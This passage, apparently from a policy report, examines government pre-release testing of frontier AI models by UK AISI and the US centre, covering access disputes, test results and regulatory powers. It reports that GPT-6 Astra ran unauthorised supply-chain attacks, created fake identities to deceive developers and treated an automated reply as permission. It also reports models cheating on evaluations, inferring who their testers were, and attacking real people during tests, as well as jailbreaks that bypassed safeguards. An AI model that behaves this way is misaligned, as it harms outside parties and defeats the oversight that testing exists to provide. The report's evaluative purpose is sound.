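CAISI had access to the models, but it may have lacked the staff to test them. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes a "tiny" office with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still had no permanent head.

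### The British exclusion from Mythos 5.1

UK AISI apparently still had access to the labs' models at the start of 2026. In April it reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Later in the year it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a letter its director, Henry de Zoete, sent to a parliamentary committee in September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the letter.

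De Zoete also acknowledged in the letter that the institute had no access to Anthropic's newest model in the same line, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", which excluded all foreign bodies, including the institute. Anthropic added in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

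That remark suggests that Anthropic was not deciding alone who could have the model. The US government had also intervened earlier in the year, blocking Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. This does not prove that officials told Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from the British. Bloomberg's original report gave no reason why the institute had not received it.

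Whether Anthropic broke its word over Mythos 5.1 depends on which promise one applies. The June 2023 pledge did not cover "all" models, and Anthropic had given the institute others. But the purpose of "early or priority access" was surely to put British testers ahead of ordinary users, and American organisations were using a model that the testers could not examine. Neither 2023 text anticipated this kind of limited release. A lab that gives a powerful model only to selected companies may say it has not yet released the model to the public, although the model is already in use.

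### What the White House asked for

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on computer security. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters story, adds that the White House and both companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request is fairly credible because it was described or confirmed by three people, including officials from both governments. Its exact wording and date are not public.

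It is less clear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two labs had launched on 22 September. If this is right, the models were already out when Politico published its story. British testers could have used them as ordinary customers, but would have missed the chance to report problems before launch and might not have had a version with the safeguards switched off.

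Kelly treats the request as the institute's second setback of the month, after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* instead presents it as the reason Anthropic withheld the model. The dates do not settle which account is right. De Zoete wrote his letter in September, before Politico published its story that month, but the White House may have made its request weeks before anyone reported it.

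The senior official gave Politico two reasons. One was that the White House wanted to review the models and ensure that US systems were secure before the labs shared the models with America's partners. "US systems" could mean American computer networks, which officials might want to protect before a model that is good at finding security flaws reached anyone abroad. Business Standard took the phrase to mean the American AI models themselves.

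If the official meant networks, the reason is sensible for a public release but weaker for UK AISI. Its testers work for an allied government and usually reach a model through the lab's computers, so they are an unlikely source of attacks on American networks. Britain also has networks to protect, and a delay in testing is likely to delay any warning to British organisations. The institute consults the UK's National Cyber Security Centre when it builds its hardest hacking tests.

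The official had a better case if the concern was the models' own behaviour. In the months before, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, sometimes while their developers were testing them. Australia had just disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to files on a government health site. A foreign tester that ran such a model without adequate containment could cause another break-in. But American testers could make the same mistake, and the US government could have asked the British to meet a containment standard instead of asking the labs to make them wait.

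The official's other reason was that the labs are American and the White House already applied the same policy to each new frontier model. The claim about policy is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its launch that same month. They could both be true if American officials reviewed Astra first and finished early enough for the British to test it too. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

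The British government did not publicly dispute or complain about the report. In a statement, it called the UK "a world leader in AI security" and said that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It added that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". Officials played down the likely effect. The timing was awkward for the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York proposing a leading role for the institute in international AI safety. An open quarrel would probably have made the request harder to reverse, and would have drawn attention to how much the institute depended on American consent.

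### How much access returned in October?

The White House reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, according to a Telegraph report that LBC summarised the day before his speech on 12 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the interval between Politico's story on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. For Mythos 5.1, it had certainly begun before Politico's story.

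On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express noted that he did not list the other models. The one he named came from Google, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. His announcement is good evidence that the institute was testing new models, but it does little to show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing theirs.

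Better evidence for OpenAI came with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a version of the model before release, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The blogger thezvi also reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the system card includes a UK AISI evaluation of the model's hacking abilities. The institute published its own results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). It had tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was giving it access that ordinary customers could not get.

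In the same post, the institute wrote that it expected to test other labs' models in the future. That statement is about one test, a simulated attack on a well-defended network, and does not mean that other labs were refusing access. But neither the post nor Narayan's announcement mentions Mythos 5.1 or any newer Anthropic model. On this evidence, the institute had access to OpenAI's models again by mid-November, but it was still unclear whether it had access to Anthropic's.

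OpenAI also continued to arrange its own outside tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one of them. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received the model on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November. It had access for 22 days before launch, about three times as long as outside evaluators had with the two Claude models of 2025. This gave OpenAI time to act on a result. An early version with its outer filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. Readers need dates like these to judge whether early access is more than a formality, and ministers have not given them for the British tests.

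### The record by model

The table shows the tests with a named model and a government tester on record, and the one known exclusion. It is not a complete list of either institute's work.

| Model | Lab | Government tester | Before or after release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | UK AISI | Before | TIME, from unnamed sources |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | UK AISI | Before | Jack Clark, in Jackson; TIME |
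| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute | Probably before | TIME, which mentions only "a version of Claude" |
| o1 | OpenAI | UK AISI | Before | TIME, citing OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | CAISI | Early access before, attacks after | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | UK AISI | Unclear | AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | UK AISI | Before | Henry de Zoete, in Mint |
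| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | No British tester as of September 2026 | No access | Henry de Zoete, in The Indian Express |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | UK AISI | Unclear; tests under way on 12 October 2026 | Kanishka Narayan, in The Indian Express |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | UK AISI | Before | OpenAI, in TRT Haber |

OpenAI has the most consistent record in this list of giving the British models before release, though in April 2024 Politico named it among the labs that had given no access. Anthropic's record is mixed, and the American government may be partly responsible. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are not on the list. They may have given governments models without announcing it, but outsiders cannot credit them for that or hold them to it.

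### Access that depends on two governments

British officials had taken care to stay on good terms with the labs, but in September 2026 that was not enough to protect their access to the models. The US government could interrupt that access by speaking to the companies, even though it had never been a party to the June 2023 pledge.

As far as the reports show, it did so with a request, not a legal order, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused. But Politico describes an uncomfortable choice between denying models to one of the world's best-resourced government testers and angering the Trump White House. A company based in the United States has far more to fear from the US government than from the British one, especially when the US government has already stopped it from releasing models to foreigners. The British could offer the labs expertise and goodwill, but could not protect them from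 their own government.

The Bletchley testing statement tied each government's role to models developed in its own country, so an American official could argue that it describes the US reviewing American models first. UK AISI had the skills to help, but the statement gave no country a right to take part.

Even a short American review could do lasting damage to British testing, because labs allow little time between finishing a model and releasing it. If a lab has a model ready three weeks before launch and the American review takes two of them, British testers would have one week, enough for automated tests but not for full expert red teaming. The problem would be worse if the review fell to CAISI, which has a small budget and no permanent head. Joint testing like the two institutes did in 2024 would avoid the delay, since both teams could start on the same day.

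Britain still had access to models after the episode. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before the dispute became public and GPT-6.2 Astra after it, and a junior minister apparently persuaded the White House to change its mind within weeks. But no published agreement prevents Washington from making the same request again. Narayan seemed aware of this, saying that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last, although he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

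Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI should rely less on privileged access and do more work that does not need it, such as setting requirements for private testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI agents have done. This would keep the institute useful in another dispute, but it would not replace the tests that Britain missed. Narayan said Britain needs to develop more technology of its own. Washington could not withhold a British frontier model from the institute, but people in Britain would presumably keep using American models too, and the institute would still need permission to test those before release.

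## What have government tests found, and how open and independent are they?

On 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American and British institutes published the results of tests they had run and shared with Anthropic before the release. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives scores for a named model, with several warnings about how to read them.

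### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Each institute ran its own tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the new model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. All three were already available, so the comparison helped estimate how much the new model would add to what people could already do.

Many of the tests used agents similar to those that ARC Evals had built. Staff first ran the tests on a practice set of tasks and fixed any faults that held the model back.

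| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% is the most that humans achieved) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Most of the differences are small. On the 40 public hacking challenges, the upgraded Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes warned that differences like this may fall within the margin of error. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also reported tuning their agents mainly for the two Claude models, which may have given Claude an advantage. It made sense to err toward overstating the new model's abilities because the institutes wanted to know whether it might be much more capable of harm than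 the others. Even with this possible advantage, Claude's scores suggest a modest improvement.

The American institute tested Claude's biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research from LAB-Bench, a public question set. Without outside tools, Claude scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables. When given software for analysing genes and proteins, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, which tests of the model alone would have missed. The British institute also tested Claude's biology skills but did not publish its findings.

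The safeguards did badly. The American testers bypassed them in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, and the British testers did so "routinely" with a mixture of public and private ones. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness, and that safeguards are only one way a company can prevent misuse. Anthropic released the model anyway. That decision is easier to defend for a model only slightly more capable than its competitors than for one that could help make a weapon.

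The safeguard tests used the model's built-in protections. The institutes' summary does not mention a helpful-only version for the other tests, so refusals may have lowered some of the scores. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected that users with more time would find better techniques. They wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign of whether the model was safe or fit for release.

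A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, which they had also tested before release.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

By 2026 UK AISI had moved from short hacking puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called "The Last Ones", which represents a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

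Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. Its performance on the range was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so it would probably have done better with a higher limit.

The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's would be, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial system. It got stuck in the office computers, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

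AISI does not say whether it tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, or whether the safeguards were on. This makes the result harder to use, because readers cannot tell whether a customer could have got the same result.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck, but the success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real gain more likely. ARC Evals had faced a similar problem in 2023, when the released version of GPT-4 did better than the one it had tested beforehand.

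### GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published results on 28 September 2026. For the test, it switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. The testers examined whether the model would attack systems outside its assignment, rather than whether it could carry out an attack on request. They ran the test in a simulation with no connection to real systems.

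Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. In the process, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

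The model often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of the attacks may therefore have resulted from an ambiguous reply that a careful supervisor would not have given. But the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

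AISI thought the test's main limitation was that the model might have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. This could have made the attacks more or less common than on real systems. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI thought it "possible" that the model would attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that, in its tests, the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI found the opposite for this kind of attack. Both findings may be correct, because OpenAI was describing its tests as a whole. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's summary could easily have missed a serious exception.

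AISI then tested how well the model could hack when told to. The target, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

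AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards here too, so the result does not show what ordinary customers could do. The network had automated protection but no security staff responding to the attack, and a mistake in its setup let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. Even so, the institute's experts had planned to use Zero Energy for several months, according to TRT Haber, and the models solved it the first time they tried. Government testers can therefore need a harder evaluation sooner than they expect.

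### What government testers can do that OpenAI's could not

UK AISI can consult the people who protect government networks, whereas the experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI had no official access to them or to state secrets. For example, the National Cyber Security Centre helped review Zero Energy's defences and then advised British organisations on what the results meant for them.

The American centre's 2026 agreements with the labs allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. There, a tester with a security clearance could ask a precise follow-up question about a weapon, which UK AISI agreed not to do on the labs' computers. No public account describes how often the centre has tested models this way or what it found.

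Labs also give the American centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards. This is less of a change than the classified work, because OpenAI had already given its outside experts a version of GPT-4 with few safeguards. Private testers can also get deep access and run difficult tests. SecureBio tested an early GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters off. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes attacks on real commercial software with no planted flaw. Irregular thanked OpenAI for the depth of testing it had allowed.

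Governments have a clearer advantage in testing many labs' models over several years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. The best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour in late 2023, and over 40% by mid-2025. AISI also tested for self-replication, a danger ARC Evals had looked for in GPT-4. Success on simplified versions of these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being asked.

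AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but some were much harder to break than others. For certain malicious requests, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as they did the other. AISI does not name the two models and wrote that the report was not meant to compare particular models or developers, so customers cannot use it to choose a safer product. Ministers, however, could presumably ask AISI which lab had the weaker safeguards, which they could not have done in the spring of 2023.

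### What the tests cannot settle

In January 2025, Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". He said more confidence would take many more resources, and given the access AISI had at the time, he thought some of the necessary experiments could be done only at the labs. AISI has since gained some new kinds of access, and in July 2026 it described attacking the systems that labs use internally to monitor their own models.

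More capable models have also made some results harder to interpret. An entry from July 2026 on AISI's list of blog posts reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut can get credit for an attack it could not carry out. In an earlier experiment, an AI agent in a supposedly isolated test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. The labs had agreed not to ask for British testers' names, but a model may be able to work out who is testing it. If it then behaves better, a good result is less reassuring.

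A test can also cause harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in ten of the exercise's 122 runs, which involved several models. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures in their own evaluations, so the risk is not limited to government testers.

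### What reaches the public

The public usually sees the results of pre-release tests only after launch. AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the joint report on Claude came out four weeks after that model's launch. The delay gives a lab time to fix a problem before attackers hear about it, but customers cannot use the findings to decide whether to adopt the model on launch day.

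Some results are never published under the model's name. No title on AISI's list of blog posts from February 2024 to late October 2026 names Gemini Ultra or the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reportedly the first models AISI tested before release. AISI's combined figures may include their scores, but readers cannot identify them.

AISI often withholds its test results and whether companies have acted on them. It told TIME that it does this for security and intellectual-property reasons. Security is a good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. For example, a list of the dangerous biology questions a model answered well would show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it. But security does not justify hiding the date of a test, the kind of access the testers had, or the fact that a lab has fixed a problem. Intellectual property is a stronger reason before launch, when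 a published score could reveal an unannounced product, than months later.

Neither the June 2023 pledge nor the Bletchley testing statement sets a rule on whether a government needs a lab's consent to publish test results. The two institutes wrote that they had shared their findings on Claude with Anthropic, but did not say they had asked its permission to release them. A lab without a formal veto might still influence publication, because the testers need its cooperation to test its next model.

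The American record is harder to assess. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, but The Decoder's account of its announcement does not give the number made public. The joint reports on Claude and o1 are two of the public ones. In June, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order. They also had it take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

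At least one assessment appeared after that. In July, UK AISI published an evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that it had carried out jointly with the American centre. The evaluation found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading American models. This may have been an exception because the result suited the White House, or because the British published it. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

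Outsiders have even less evidence of whether labs act on what governments find. The best examples come from the companies. When the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, its staff first thought that attackers could not use them. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI published an account of this work and wrote that its collaboration with the two governments had led to "real-world security improvements". The account is useful, but OpenAI chose which example to publish.

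OpenAI also said that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against risky hacking requests and extra checks for people who wanted wider access. It did not say whether UK AISI's results led to any of these changes. SecureBio's report on the same model is more informative because it gives results from before and after a fix. A government could publish the same kind of comparison without revealing any dangerous questions.

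### Independence from the labs

UK AISI depends on the labs for much of its staff as well as its access. TIME reported that it had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These researchers are hard to replace because few people elsewhere have worked on frontier models. But they may be testing former colleagues' work, and some may hope to return to the industry. Publishing rules about what staff can test after changing jobs would help with this conflict of interest more than refusing to hire them.

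The institute also works with some of the companies it tests. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. These arrangements may give its researchers access they could not get otherwise, but they also give the institute more to lose if it falls out with the companies.

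Even so, the institute has published results unfavourable to labs. In September 2026 it reported on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test before that model's release in November. This is encouraging, but outsiders cannot know whether the institute has withheld worse findings to protect its access.

Companies that the American centre evaluates have supported it. In June, OpenAI argued for giving it more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may have done so because the centre is too friendly to it, or because it preferred a tester it already knew. The White House was giving security officials more influence over testing, and they might delay a release that a civilian office would not.

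### Independence from politicians

The White House's control over the American centre increased during 2026. In April the centre's director, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job after a few days, and some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarises reporting by The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing in June.

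By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary.

In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cited two former government officials who said that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that President Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and ordered a report on the risks of AI.

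Critics told AP that political officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer connection to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which would help such a small office. Both could happen. AP did not report that anyone had changed a test result, but the order to stop publishing had already made such a change harder to detect. An informal reporting line makes detection harder still, because it may leave no record of who asked for what.

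There is also a case for keeping some of this work close to the White House, because a finding about a cyberweapon is of little use unless it reaches the people who defend the country's networks. But they could receive the full report while the centre publishes a version without the dangerous details. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, warned AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

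UK AISI is also part of a government department, so ministers could put similar pressure on it. The Prime Minister received the Zero Energy findings before making a statement on keeping AI under human control, and AISI published them the next day. Briefing him first was sensible because the results concerned an immediate threat to British networks. AISI also disclosed that its own tests had led to attacks on real people and organisations, which is a good sign that ministers allow it to publish bad news.

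## Can a government require a test or hold back a release?

UK AISI can publish the finding that a model attacked systems outside its assignment, but it cannot order the lab to hand over its next model for testing or block a model's release. At the start of December 2026, American officials also needed a lab's consent to test a model, although they had found another way to block its release. The European Commission has stronger powers, but most of them begin only once a model is on sale.

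| | Can it demand access before release? | Can it test the model itself? | Can it delay or stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | Yes, if the lab agrees | It has no general power to do so |
| US federal government | No | Yes, if the lab agrees | It has no general power, but has used export controls to restrict a released model |
| European Union | Generally not | Yes, once the model is on the market | Not in advance, but it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

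### Britain's promised law

Labour, which had promised compulsory independent tests while in opposition, won the general election of July 2024. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation, the new government promised to look for a suitable way to regulate developers of the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* advised ministers that they need not put everything into the first bill. In August 2025 the government was still preparing to consult on a bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Fourteen months later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

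In a speech on 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He told labs not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but he had no power to make them comply. Most of the legal changes he described concerned reporting and reviewing serious incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

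The same day, AISI published its views on good technical practice for labs and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements, which it had no power to impose. AISI also depends on the labs' cooperation, which gives it good reason not to campaign for power over them, so its restraint is weak evidence that compulsion would be a mistake.

The government soon went further than Narayan's speech had suggested. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that by 24 October the government had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The article criticises the clause and describes the discretion it would give ministers as very broad. If Parliament passes it in that form, British officials could for the first time test a model against a lab's wishes, though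 that power alone would not let them delay a release.

The bill was then before the House of Lords, where Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI and Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government was resisting the single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for a separate law. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no statutory access to models and no power to stop them. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it found that they used different thresholds and each judged its own systems against them. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could delay or prohibit a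 release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration came close to requiring tests in the spring of 2026. On 4 May, the day before the American centre announced its new agreements with labs, the administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review of models before release. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. An early draft of Trump's executive order on AI would have made the review mandatory. A later draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, would have given the government 90 days with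 each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order that Trump signed on 2 June made participation voluntary and cut the period to "up to 30 days". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also rules out using its section on model testing to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Thirty days is a maximum, so a lab could take part by giving officials a model for only two days.

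Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified set of tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A lab can ask whether a model it is developing meets that threshold and, if it does, give the government access. The lab and officials can then choose together which "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, will get the model early.

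JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but the order puts them before the lab gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be much earlier. The order's timing improves on the 2023 promises to Britain, because a lab that follows the American procedure should let officials examine a model like Mythos before selected companies receive it.

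The order covers fewer risks than the tests that UK AISI and the American centre already run. The classified benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a pathogen might never count as covered. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, objected that companies could still release powerful models as they chose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). They gave up little by supporting it, since they still decide whether to release their models.

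The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already hold security clearances and do not depend on AI developers for money. Outside checks would lengthen the 30-day review, but the delay seems worthwhile because labs and the public cannot check a classified benchmark.

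### A framework that nobody outside has read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it by the 1 August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments. A White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, published the day before officials briefed the industry).

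Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that briefing on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

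Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but no good reason to hide how long a review takes, what access the testers get or what happens after a bad result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a lab that says it followed the framework did anything demanding.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the order creates an extensive system for reviewing models, even though participation is voluntary. Congress could later make that system compulsory. Until then, a lab might hesitate to refuse a request from a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports.

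### How Washington stopped a model it had no power to review

The government used those other powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic had just launched two closely related models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, adds that the letter cited export-control laws but gave no reason for the restriction.

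The restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody that evening, so Lutnick's order about foreigners had the effect of a recall, although it did not require Anthropic to cut off American customers.

Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak of Fable 5. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, according to Anthropic's account in The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its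 own evidence. But if Anthropic's description is right, this jailbreak was weaker than those the two institutes reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which led to no restriction.

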